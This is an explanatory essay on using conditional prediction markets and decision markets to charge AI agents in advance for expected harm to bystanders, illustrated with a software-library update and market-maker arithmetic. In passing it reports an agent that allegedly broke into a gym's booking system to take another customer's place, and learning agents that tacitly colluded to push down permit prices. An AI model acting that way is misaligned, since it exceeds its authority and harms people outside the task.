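# Conditional prediction markets and decision markets for pricing the harm of AI agents' actions

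## Why an agent might be charged for harm it has not yet caused

A harm charge is a sum that an AI agent must pay before it acts, equal to the forecast harm that its action adds for other people. An AI agent here is software that carries out tasks for someone, such as placing orders or changing code, without a person approving each step. The forecast could come from a prediction market, in which people bet on a future event and the price of the bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The scheme combines a tax on damage to bystanders, which economists have long wanted, with the use of betting markets to advise on decisions, which the economist Robin Hanson has argued for since the 1990s.

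In a hypothetical example, an agent whose task ends on Friday proposes to push an update to a software library that many other firms use. The update is worth $50,000 to the agent, but it may contain a fault that brings those firms' systems down within the next 90 days and costs them $1 million. If the chance of that is 3%, the firms' expected loss is $30,000, and nothing in the agent's task makes it take that loss into account.

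### Externalities and corrective charges

Economists call such a loss an externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is the textbook example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents that place orders for a company, where a bad order can hurt a rival seller or a manufacturer that never agreed to give the agent any authority. Repetition makes the harm worse, because an agent that misreads a page keeps placing bad orders until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk would place only one.

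Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described an Australian case in August 2026 in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another customer's spot. The stakes were low, but that customer had no say in what the agent did.

A corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax, makes the decision-maker pay for outsiders' losses. In the library example, the agent would pay $30,000, keep $20,000 and push the update. By the economist's standard that is the right result, because the update creates more value than it destroys. If the chance of an outage were 6%, the charge would be $60,000 and the agent would do better to leave the library alone, so nobody would need to forbid the update. The charge covers only harm added relative to a default action, which here is leaving the library as it is. *The Limits of Predicting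 Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives the usual definition, on which a decision harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. The charge therefore excludes any outage that the old version would have caused anyway.

A price alone can change behaviour substantially. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) models two imaginary oil refineries that earn 20 cents a litre. With no price on pollution, both run at full capacity and emit about 300,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day. With a charge of $190 a ton, they cut production by a little over two-fifths, and emissions fall by about nine-tenths.

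### Why a later penalty fails to move the agent

The law mostly deals with externalities afterwards, through liability. Injured people sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes others careful. This works only if whoever is choosing cares about that prospect. An agent's planning horizon is the time beyond which it gives no weight to what happens. Ng and colleagues model an agent as picking the action with the highest expected sum of rewards between now and its horizon. In their example, a treasure lies at the end of a tunnel 100 steps long, and an agent that looks only 50 steps ahead sees no value in entering the tunnel.

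Now suppose the agent faces a lawsuit instead of a treasure. If the outage comes on day 60, the damages fall long after Friday, so the agent values the update at the full $50,000 whether the chance of an outage is 3% or 50%. Raising the damages tenfold changes nothing, because the agent gives no weight to anything after Friday. A charge on Thursday falls within the agent's horizon, but it must be subtracted from whatever the agent is maximising. Ng and colleagues write the agent's payoff at each step as its reward minus its payment. A bill to an account that the agent's objective leaves out would have no more effect than the lawsuit.

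Liability falls on the company that built or deployed the agent, not on the agent itself. That company will still be there on day 60, and it can test, restrict or retrain its software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But a general policy of care does not settle whether this particular update is worth the risk. To apply its expected liability to a single action, the company would have to deduct an estimate of the harm when the agent acts, which amounts to charging the agent for that harm in advance.

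Liability also leaves a good deal of harm uncompensated. Calo thinks that, under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of negligence, so a victim who cannot prove negligence may go unpaid. Some victims will not know whom to sue. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, which can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. Even when a victim knows whom to sue, the harm may have several joint causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists three for one harmful order, namely the seller's web page, the model that followed it and the authority that let the agent place orders. Each of these gaps lowers the damages that the company behind an agent expects to pay, and so the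 amount of care that is financially worthwhile for it.

### Where the forecast could come from

Charging for harm in advance requires an estimate, so it matters a lot who makes it. A regulator can do it when harm comes in countable units, like the refineries' tons, but the harm from a software update has no such unit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement among the main difficulties of taxing AI, even for broad activities. Insurers already price individual risks. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposed protocol in which an underwriter prices the risk that an agent will fail, charges a premium and reimburses the user if it does. This protects the user but not the firms downstream, and the protocol's designers say accurate models for pricing the risk will be the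 real bottleneck. The possible victims know their own businesses and could report what they stand to lose, but they have every reason to exaggerate. A market pays anyone, victim or not, for improving the forecast, but it needs traders and money to attract them.

The exaggeration problem has a known remedy, at least on paper. Economists call it the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, after the three who developed it, and Ng and colleagues apply it to agents that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and reward. At each step every participant reports how much it values each possible joint action. The mechanism picks the action with the highest total, call it c, and participant i then pays

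pᵢ = maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(c)

where vⱼ(a) is the value that participant j reports for action a. In words, i pays the gap between the best the others could have had and what they actually get.

Suppose the agent reports that the update is worth $50,000 to it, and the firms together report a loss of $30,000. The reported net gain is $20,000, so the update goes ahead. The firms would have done best with no update, which is worth zero to them, so the agent pays the $30,000 they lose, which equals the corrective charge. Lying would not lower the charge for the update, because the agent's report affects the formula only through the choice of action. If the agent understates its value, it may lose a profitable update, and if it overstates, it may win one that costs more than it is worth.

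Ng and colleagues' scheme lets each participant have its own horizon. The agent's valuation stops at Friday, while the firms' valuations run as far ahead as the firms plan. The agent's payment is due at the step where it acts, so it is charged by Friday for an outage that the firms expect on day 60.

This works only if the firms can foresee the harm. Ng and colleagues derive their valuations by assuming that every participant has full knowledge of the environment, and they call their own assumptions "extreme". A firm that doesn't know its payroll software uses the library will report a loss of zero, so the agent will pay nothing for the harm to that firm. Ng and colleagues then have participants learn valuations from past interactions, but these provide little information about an outage that has never happened. They also warn that truthful reporting may be harder to secure from participants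 who are still learning.

Victims may also dislike the terms. Suppose a single firm carries the whole risk and its expected loss is $60,000. If it reports that loss honestly, the update is blocked, and the same formula makes the firm pay $50,000, the value the agent would have gained from the update, even though the firm is no better off than before. Ng and colleagues note that in an ordinary sale, the rule likewise makes a seller pay to keep its own goods. Their remedies require the mechanism to put in its own money.

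Learning agents may also bid in ways that lower the price they pay. Ng and colleagues had the two refineries bid for 15,000 emission permits in five successive auctions, with the winner of each paying the loser's bid. When both bid the extra profit that the permits would bring, the average price was about $750. When each refinery used reinforcement learning to raise its own profit, the price settled around $100. With a reward for joint profit, it fell to zero, though the two agents never communicated and saw only each other's permit holdings. A permit price differs from a forecast of harm because it reflects what polluters will pay under a fixed cap, but software that can influence the price it pays may well learn to do so in either case.

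### Betting markets that advise decisions

A market can price a harm that its potential victims know nothing about, because other people can bet on it. For example, a developer who has read the update's code can bet on an outage without owning any of the machines that would go down.

In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts on a well-defined future event. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes the price as their collective prediction. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of an outage trades at three cents, the implied chance of an outage is about 3%. Someone who thinks the chance is 6% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

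The price of a plain bet on an outage would mix the danger of the update with the chance that the agent never pushes it. A conditional contract separates the two. It is a bet on an outcome that counts only if a stated action happens; otherwise the contract is void and the market returns all stakes. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets ran contracts on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on which candidate the Republicans nominated. Berg and Rietz (2003) argue in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* that the party could have used those prices when choosing its nominee.

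Hanson moves from forecasting to advising in *Policy Markets*, a web page from the same year. He imagines bets on whether the United States will go to war, with one set called off if Bill Clinton loses the election and another called off if he wins. The difference between the two prices estimates how much the choice of president changes the chance of war. For the library, one price would estimate outages if the agent pushes the update, another would estimate outages if it does not, and the harm charge would be based on the difference.

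A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, whose prices help determine which action somebody takes. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates the concept to a web page of 25 April 1996 and calls it a simple combination of two old ideas, that speculative markets pool information well and that information is most valuable when it bears on a specific choice. He published the journal version, "Decision Markets", in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he recalls that he soon began to call its application to government "futarchy". By his account, organisations have begun to try decision markets only in the last few years.

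A harm charge would create a decision market even if nobody intended one. The agent still makes the choice, but at a price of three cents it pays $30,000 and goes ahead with the update, while at six cents it would owe $60,000 and stops. The price therefore influences whether the update happens, and so whether the contracts on it ever pay out. This leads to the known problems of decision markets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) says that making real decisions with such a mechanism "generally appears to be a hard problem".

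As of October 2026, there appears to be no pilot in which a conditional market sets what an AI agent pays before acting, and no published proposal for the complete design, though its parts exist separately. *Using Information Markets to Improve Public Decision Making* offers a precedent for using market prices to help determine payments, mainly in pay-for-performance contracts in public policy. In Ng and colleagues' work, learning agents pay a charge, but the forecast comes from the participants' own reports. People do bet on other kinds of AI questions, but *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* criticizes some of these as coarse, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June.

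Any first attempt would face two practical limits. The first is enforcement. Ng and colleagues concede that no one can enforce their payments on powerful agents outside platforms designed for the purpose, and a market-based charge has the same weakness. The sponsor, who runs and subsidises the market and collects the money, would have to control something the agent needs, such as the registry that distributes the library. The second limit is cost. *Issues In Information Market Design* observes that the cost of asking questions through markets seems to depend more on how many questions are asked than on which ones, and recommends saving markets for the biggest decisions. An agent may take thousands of small actions in a day. A library update that reaches many firms might justify its own market, but a single purchase order almost certainly would not.

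## How a conditional market produces a harm charge

The sponsor calculates the harm charge by multiplying the difference between the two conditional prices by the size of the loss.

### From proposal to settlement

Suppose the agent in the library example wants to push its update on Friday. On Monday it files the exact code with the sponsor, which in this case is the registry that distributes the library. The sponsor publishes the code so that traders can judge the change. If the update fixes a security hole that attackers have not yet found, publishing the code could reveal the hole before the fix is released.

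The sponsor then defines the harm as an outage that is caused by a fault in the library and costs other firms $1 million. It sets the deadline at 90 days after Friday, names a judge, and states the default action, which is to leave the library as it is. The sponsor has to set these terms before anyone trades, because a later change would shift money between people who have already bet.

Two markets now open, and in each a contract pays $1 if the outage happens by the deadline. By Thursday the contract for pushing the update trades at $0.03. The contract for leaving the library alone trades at $0.01, since the current version has faults too. The sponsor closes trading at an announced hour and computes

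charge = L × (p_act − p_default)

where L is the loss that the contract covers, p_act is the price if the agent acts and p_default is the price under the default action. In the example this gives $1 million × 0.02 = $20,000. The update is worth $50,000 to the agent, so it pays and goes ahead. Had traders put the price of the update contract at $0.07, the charge would have been $60,000 and the agent would have left the library alone.

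If the agent pushes the update, the sponsor voids the default market and returns its stakes. The update market settles when the outage happens or the 90 days run out. If the agent does not push the update, the sponsor voids the update market instead.

Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, shows how to design contracts so that a trade is void if its condition is not met. A trader exchanges $1 for a pair of tokens, one worth $1 if the agent pushes the update and one worth $1 if it does not. The trader then buys outage contracts with the "push" token and keeps the other. If the agent does not push the update, the outage contracts are worthless, but the token the trader kept pays back the $1. Hanson also advises using prices from just before the decision and telling traders when that will be, partly because a conditional price can otherwise diverge from the harm the action causes.

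The formula can produce a negative charge. If an update repairs a dangerous fault, the default is riskier than the update, and the sponsor would owe the agent money. Paying can be justified because the repair makes other firms safer, but it also rewards an agent for making the default worse on purpose. Setting the charge to zero in such cases avoids this problem but removes the incentive to make repairs.

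### Writing the contract

A charge based on a badly worded contract will be wrong even if the traders forecast well. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five components that a conditional forecast of AI harm must specify. Abaluck wants AI models with access to a laboratory's internal records to make the forecasts, and regulators to step in when the probabilities rise. The forecasts would still have to be as precise as a contract on a commercial prediction market. The library contract must specify the same five components.

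| Component | Abaluck's example | Library update |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys "GPT-7" with general API access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The agent pushes the filed code on Friday |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An outage costs other firms $1 million |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 | 90 days after Friday |
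| Scope | Worldwide | Every firm that uses the library, except the agent's owner |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a but-for or substantial contributing factor | A fault in the library is a but-for cause |

A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. The sponsor's wording of this component affects the arithmetic. If the contract required a fault in *the update*, it could never pay out in the default market, so the default price would be zero and one market would be enough. This simpler approach is exact if the old version carries no risk.

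Otherwise the simple wording can make the charge too high. Suppose the update adds a fault with a 3% chance of causing an outage and removes an old fault with a 1% chance. Total risk goes from 1% to 3%, and the two-market charge is $20,000. A contract on outages caused by the update would trade at three cents and produce a charge of $30,000, because its price doesn't subtract the 1% risk that the update removed.

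The default contract should count only if nobody pushes this code, or a light rewrite of it, during the 90 days. Otherwise the agent could decline to push the code on Friday and then push it on Monday, and any outage would be recorded as harm that would have happened anyway.

Real outages also don't come in units of exactly $1 million. One answer is a contract for each band of losses, with the charge equal to the sum over bands:

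charge = Σₖ Lₖ × (p_act,ₖ − p_default,ₖ)

Here is an illustration with three bands, treating each as a single loss.

| Loss | Price if acted | Price if default | Contribution to charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | $3,000 |
| $1 million | 0.03 | 0.01 | $20,000 |
| $10 million | 0.002 | 0.0005 | $15,000 |

The total is $38,000, so a sponsor that ran only the $1 million contract would miss nearly half the expected harm. Much of the missing amount comes from a price difference of 0.0015, which is hard for a market to estimate accurately.

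The sponsor could instead run a single contract in each market that pays in proportion to the loss, for example $1 for a $10 million outage and 10 cents for a $1 million one. In his slides, Hanson prices such an asset by adding up each possible payment times its probability. With the same numbers, the contract would trade at $0.0055 if the agent acts and $0.0017 if it does not, and multiplying the difference by $10 million gives $38,000 again. Traders then have one price to estimate instead of three, but the contract's $1 cap leaves out any loss above $10 million.

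### The automated market maker

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer must find a seller. A market about one software update may have four interested people, no two of them online at the same time. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a program that is always ready to trade, at prices that move with each purchase. The program is a market scoring rule, an automated market maker that pays each trader for the change they make to the forecast.

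The program keeps count of the contracts it has sold. Let qᵢ be the number that pay $1 if outcome i happens. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, state the cost function and the price as

C(q) = b ln Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b)

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

A trade costs the change it causes in the cost function C. The price of a contract is the slope of C, which is the cost per contract of buying a very small amount. Prices always lie between zero and one and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. The larger the liquidity parameter b, the more money it takes to move the price.

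If the count starts at zero, a yes/no market opens at 0.5, which would be far too high for an outage. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives a single-contract version of the cost function, C(q) = b ln(exp((q + a)/b) + 1), where a sets the opening price. With b = $10,000, an opening price of $0.03 requires a = 10,000 × ln(0.03/0.97), or about −34,761.

Now suppose a developer reads the update, finds a code path that nobody has tested, and puts the chance of an outage at 7%. She buys until the price reaches that level. The formulas give

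contracts bought = b ln[(0.07/0.93) / (0.03/0.97)] ≈ 8,894

cost = b ln(0.97/0.93) ≈ $421

She has paid an average of 4.7 cents per contract. If the agent pushes the update and the outage follows, she collects $8,894, a profit of $8,473. If the agent pushes the update and nothing breaks, she loses her $421. By her own estimate, her expected profit is about $201 if the update goes ahead. But her purchase has raised the charge to $60,000, so the agent doesn't push the update, the sponsor returns her $421, and she earns nothing even though her warning may have been correct.

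Leave that problem aside for a moment. If the update were certain to go ahead, she would have a good reason to stop at exactly 7%. Her profit if the outage happens is b ln(0.07/0.03), and her result if it does not is b ln(0.93/0.97). In both cases this is the change in a logarithmic score, b times the log of the probability given to what actually happened. A trader who believes that the chance is p and moves the price to r therefore wants to maximise

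p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

The slope of this expression is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. The logarithmic score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. The payment also depends on the previous price, but the trader cannot change that price, as Conitzer (2009) points out in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*.

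This argument applies to someone who trades once. Conitzer describes a trader who pushes the price the wrong way, waits for others to draw the wrong conclusion, and then trades against them at the distorted price.

The sponsor's loss does not grow with the number of traders. Suppose an auditor reads the same code, thinks the developer is too pessimistic, and moves the price from 0.07 to 0.05. If the agent pushes and the outage happens, the developer gains $8,473 and the auditor loses $3,365, so the sponsor loses $5,108. That equals b ln(0.05/0.03), which depends only on the opening and closing prices.

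Since no closing price can exceed one, the sponsor's worst-case loss is

b ln(1 / opening price of the outcome that occurs)

In the example, the sponsor can lose at most $35,066 if the outage happens and $305 if it does not. The sponsor would lose the full $35,066 only if traders were certain of the outage by Thursday, before the update has run anywhere. The default market, opening at $0.01 with the same b, could cost the sponsor up to $46,052. Only one of the two markets ever counts, so the sponsor needs a reserve of $46,052, not the sum of both markets' maximum losses.

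The sponsor's expected payment is far lower. Hanson shows that if the market opens at the sponsor's honest estimate, this payment is at most b times the estimate's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. For an estimated 3% chance and b = $10,000, that limit is about $1,350.

Hanson therefore advises the sponsor to open the market at its own best estimate. Opening at 0.5 would reduce the sponsor's worst-case loss to $6,931, but traders would promptly push the price down to 0.03, and if nothing broke, the sponsor would owe them $6,627 for information it already had.

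Choosing b is harder. If b is $10,000, a $421 trade is enough to reverse the agent's decision. If b is $100,000, reversing it costs $4,211, but the sponsor's worst-case loss in the update market rises to about $351,000. Moshrefi and colleagues note that US federal rules bar exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket from taking a side of any trade, so a sponsor using an existing platform would presumably have to run the market maker as an outside participant.

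### Paying traders in contracts or in scores

In the design so far, the agent's choice follows directly from the charge. Research on honest forecasting in decision markets relies instead on a decision rule that turns the closing prices into a probability for each action. The decision-maker then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. The rule must have full support, meaning that every action has a nonzero probability. We denote the probability of the drawn action by φ.

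In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues pay traders by score. The sponsor voids the markets for the actions not taken and divides every score in the remaining market by φ, the probability that the sponsor would take that action. If a market has a one-in-ten chance of counting, its traders get ten times their score when it does count, so no trader gains by steering the decision toward a market they favour.

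*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a method meant to feel more like ordinary trading. People buy contracts at the quoted price, and each winning contract pays 1/φ dollars. If the decision-maker does not take an action, contracts on it pay nothing and buyers get no refund. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader expects the same profit under either method. The table below applies both methods to the developer's $421 trade, with an 80% chance that the update goes ahead.

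| What happens | Scoring-rule form | Securities form |
|---|---|---|
| Update pushed, outage | +$10,591 | +$10,697 |
| Update pushed, no outage | −$526 | −$421 |
| Update not pushed | $0 | −$421 |
| Expected profit if she believes 7% | $201 | $201 |

With securities, she can't lose more than she paid. Under the scoring rule, her possible loss grows as φ shrinks. It reaches $4,211 if the update has only a 10% chance, and the sponsor would have to make sure she could cover it.

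In the securities form, the sponsor bears the extra risk. Someone could pay $1 million for a million contracts on an outage and a million on no outage, all in the update market, without moving the price. If the update goes ahead, the sponsor owes $1.25 million. Otherwise it keeps the $1 million. The sponsor breaks even on average, but it could lose $250,000 on this purchase, and nothing limits how many of these bundles people buy. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that no reserve fixed in advance is sure to be enough. They suggest having outside insurers take on this risk, probably for a fee.

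Neither form works for an agent that decides by comparing the charge with $50,000. Once the update contract trades above six cents, that agent will certainly hold back, so φ for the update is zero and dividing by it is impossible. The plain design with returned stakes can still run, but it doesn't guarantee honest forecasts.

### When the agent pays

The money has to leave the agent's budget by Friday, which rules out some otherwise sensible ways of collecting it, such as a refundable deposit. The agent would put down $1 million, and the sponsor would return it after 90 days if there had been no outage. A patient decision-maker who put the chance of an outage at 3% would see an expected cost of $30,000, but an agent that gives no weight to anything after Friday would see a cost of $1 million and never push an update.

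The deposit works better if the agent can sell the right to the refund. A buyer who also thinks the chance is 3% would pay about $970,000 for it, ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk. The agent is then $30,000 poorer by Friday, and the price of the refund serves the same purpose as the update contract. A deduction for the default risk would still need its own forecast. The drawback is that somebody has to tie up $1 million for three months over a single software update.

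Climate economists have worked on similar ideas. Lemoine (2022) proposes "carbon shares", a deposit-refund scheme in which the regulator estimates climate damage as it occurs and markets forecast later damage. Hsu (2011), in *A Prediction Market for Climate Outcomes*, combines a carbon tax with tradable permits to emit in future years. In a later article for the Cato Institute, Hsu explains that the tax would depend on a basket of climate outcomes, such as global mean temperature, and that emitters could use a permit instead of paying it. The permit's price therefore reflects a forecast of the climate. Aliakbari and McKitrick, in *Information Aggregation in a Prediction Market for Climate Outcomes*, study a version in which certificates exempt an emitter from a future tax tied to temperature. An emitter that buys an exemption today pays the forecast price of a later bill that depends on harm,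 which is roughly what the agent does on Thursday.

The sponsor could correct the bill once it knows what happened, refunding the $20,000 if the library ran smoothly and demanding the full loss if it did not. The agent would have finished its task by then, so the correction could not change what it did. For the company behind the agent, the correction would turn the charge back into liability, with the usual risk that the company cannot pay. Worse, a company that expects a refund 97% of the time has good reason to tell its agent not to take the charge seriously.

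If the sponsor charges $20,000 for each of 50 updates, it collects $1 million, the cost of the one extra outage it should expect among them. A single quarter without an outage is therefore not evidence of overcharging. A sponsor with a long record can check whether its charges are too high or too low overall and adjust future ones without reopening old bills.

### Who receives the money

If the potential victims received the money, they would have a reason to inflate the price. Suppose the true chance of an outage is 3% and the firms that use the library share whatever the agent pays. One of them could spend $261 to push the price up to $0.055. The charge would rise from $20,000 to $45,000, still low enough for the agent to go ahead, and the firm would lose about $71 on the trade on average. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back down, if they noticed before Thursday's close.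 A sponsor that kept the money would have the same incentive, and the sponsor also picks the judge and the opening price.

Compensating firms for their actual losses, instead of dividing the charge among them, removes their gain from a high price. It also gives a firm that expects full compensation less reason to keep a backup.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory fee that AI developers would pay a government before each large training run. Much of the revenue would go to safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they find most useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. The equivalent for the library would be a fund for code audits. Some of the money could also pay for the markets, since a $20,000 charge easily covers the update market's average cost of at most $1,350. But if the charge stops the update,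 the sponsor collects nothing and must still pay for the default market.

### Harm that the company also pays for in court

If victims of an outage can sue, the company may pay twice for the same expected harm, once through the charge and once in damages. It would then block updates that are worth their risk.

Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that liability should apply in full and a tax should cover only the harm for which nobody sues. This is because liability just makes people pay for harm that occurs, whereas a tax requires the state to know the expected harm beforehand. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* adds that a tax usually cannot take account of everything that affects expected harm, and suggests that this helps explain why corrective taxes are rare outside pollution.

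A price for each individual action should narrow that gap, because traders can consider details that no tax schedule would list. Traders still can't see how carefully the company tested its agent in private. Liability affects that testing too, which is a good reason to keep it.

Shavell's rule needs some adapting for an agent that ignores lawsuits. Suppose victims have a 60% chance of recovering their losses. Of the $20,000 in added expected harm, the company already expects to pay $12,000 in damages, so the sponsor should collect only $8,000. But an agent that counts only the $8,000 will push updates that do more harm than good. The company can therefore subtract the full $20,000 from whatever the agent is maximising, while paying the sponsor $8,000. It has no reason to subtract less, since it expects to pay $20,000 in total.

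The 60% figure is the hardest to defend because, Axios reports, lawyers still dispute whether companies should be strictly liable for what their agents do or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Under the second rule, a company that took those precautions would owe no damages, and the full $20,000 should go to the sponsor.

Trout instead has the fee buy an indemnity, so that the government covers the developer's liability. This also avoids double payment, but it weakens the developer's incentive to take any care that the fee does not reflect.

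### Harms that no judge can verify

Traders forecast the judge's ruling, which may not match the harm. If half of all outages go unreported or can't be traced to the library, a contract that should trade at three cents will trade at one and a half, which halves the charge without any improvement in safety.

A judge settling a contract needs a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that no liability rule can work without such a record. The sponsor could reject proposals from agents that do not keep one. If investigations are expensive, the sponsor could pick one update in ten at random, investigate it thoroughly, and void the contracts on the rest. Traders would still have reason to forecast the true result, but their expected profit would fall to a tenth unless the sponsor raised the stakes.

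Some harms are impossible for any judge to assess. A weakness that lets someone copy data unnoticed may never come to light, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to settle bets or pay them. Trout's proposal, which is aimed at catastrophes for which no one could be held to account afterwards, replaces the market with a survey of experts. The survey uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and experts are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted. If experts expect 10% of the panel to put a risk above 5%, and 25% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as they expect a large enough majority of the others to be honest.

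Developers would take part in Trout's survey although they gain from low estimates, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee, filling most of the panel with independent experts, and fining collusion. The survey might run once a year, which could suit a handful of large training runs but not an agent that files a new update every week. For software, a panel could at best set standard charges for broad types of change. Unlike settling a bet, the method also never compares the answers with what actually happened, so the sponsor pays the experts even when most of them make the same mistake.

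## Why traders may not be paid for a warning that stops an action

The developer who found an untested code path in the library update earned nothing, because her purchase stopped the update and voided her bet. A trader who expects this will trade differently, so the price will be too low for the updates that the charge should stop.

### How a trader can profit from a worse decision

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a project manager who has to hire one of two software developers, A or B. One conditional market forecasts whether A would finish the project on time, another does the same for B, and the manager hires the developer whose market has the higher price. The current prices are 60% for A and 80% for B. A trader with better information believes that A's chance is actually 70% and that B's price is right.

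If the trader is honest, she raises A's price to 70% and leaves B's alone. The manager then hires B and voids the market on A, so she earns nothing for what she knew about A. She does better if she also pushes B's price down to, say, 65%. The manager then hires A, and she is paid for correctly moving A's price from 60% to 70%. With the library example's market maker, she would earn about $216 on average for that correction. Her false claim about B costs her nothing, because B isn't hired and nobody learns how B would have done. The manager ends up with a developer who has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

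In a later example, from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and a trader has bad news about the favourite. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths, but the trader knows that solar's chance is really one-third. If she says so, the company picks wind, and her expected score is zero because she had nothing to add about wind. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company picks solar, and her expected score is 2/9 under the quadratic scoring rule, another proper scoring rule. So she is rewarded for the bad news about solar only if the company invests in solar anyway.

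Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. They studied the rule of always taking the action with the best forecast, and proved that no scoring rule can give every trader in such a market a reason to be honest, even a trader who makes only one forecast. The market on a rejected action never settles, so no payment formula can reward or penalise what a trader said about it. *Carroll Mechanisms* explains that, as a result, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may still gain by bringing about a worse one. For a single adviser rather than a market, Othman and Sandholm did find payments that make it worthwhile to name the best action.

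### What a warning earns in the library market

From here on, the example assumes that the old version of the library carries no risk. The default price is then zero, the charge is $1 million times the price of the update contract, and the agent gives up the update once that price rises above $0.05.

Suppose a trader learns that the true chance of an outage is 10%. If the update goes ahead, a trader who believes the chance is p and moves the price from r₀ to r expects to earn

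b × [p ln(r/r₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀))]

With b = $10,000, an honest trade up to $0.10 gives

10,000 × [0.10 ln(0.10/0.03) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.97)] ≈ 1,204 − 674 = $530

and a trade that stops just below $0.05 gives

10,000 × [0.10 ln(0.05/0.03) + 0.90 ln(0.95/0.97)] ≈ 511 − 188 = $323

| | Buys up to $0.10 | Stops just below $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts bought | 12,789 | 5,317 |
| Cost | $749 | $208 |
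| Profit if the update goes out and an outage follows | $12,040 | $5,108 |
| Expected profit if the update goes out | $530 | $323 |
| Charge | $100,000 | just under $50,000 |
| Agent's choice | drops the update | pushes the update |
| What she actually expects to earn | $0 | $323 |

Her expected profit rises until the price reaches ten cents, so she buys up to the last price at which the agent still acts. She earns $323 by keeping the price low enough for the agent to go ahead. The agent pays just under $50,000 and pushes an update that costs other firms $100,000 on average. Since the update is worth $50,000, the net social loss is $50,000.

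Competition does not fix this. A second trader who also knows that the chance is 10% has no reason to correct the price, because buying enough to lift it above five cents would void her bet too.

In practice, traders may not know the agent's limit, which helps a little. Suppose they think the update is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $200,000 to the agent. If a trader moves the price to her honest estimate of ten cents, there is a 50% chance that the agent acts, and she expects to make $265. If she stops at roughly 7.5 cents, the agent is more likely to act, and she expects about $305. The price then conveys part of her warning but still understates the danger by about a quarter.

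The same market does pay a trader who discovers that a feared update is safe. If the price stood at six cents and she learned that the true chance was 2%, she would push the price down to two cents, the update would go ahead, and she would expect to earn about $189. But the sponsor pays nothing to a trader who discovers that a trusted update is dangerous.

A false alarm also costs the trader nothing. If the market price is correct at three cents, the $261 purchase that could inflate a victim's payout would now raise the charge to $55,000. The agent would then abandon an update with a net value of $20,000, and the sponsor would refund the $261. If the purchase comes just before the close, nobody has time to correct the price. A firm that fears the outage might use the same free trade to give a true warning. The sponsor cannot tell a true warning from a false one because neither trader risks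 money.

### The default price goes untested

If the old version does carry some risk, traders can also distort the price in the default market. The sponsor voids that market whenever the agent acts, so traders lose nothing by moving its price as long as the update goes out.

Suppose the default price is $0.01, as before. The trader raises the update contract to its honest price of $0.10. On its own, this would produce a charge of $90,000 and stop the update. She then spends $518 to raise the default price to $0.06. The charge falls to $40,000, the agent pays it and acts, and the sponsor returns her $518. She now expects the full $530 for her accurate forecast about the update. This is another form of the lie about developer B, and it is more profitable than stopping early. An observer who checked only the update market would find nothing wrong, because the price there was correct.

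### Why random actions restore honesty

Chen and colleagues proved that traders regain an incentive to report honestly if the decision rule gives every action a positive probability and the sponsor divides scores by φ, as in the scoring-rule form described earlier.

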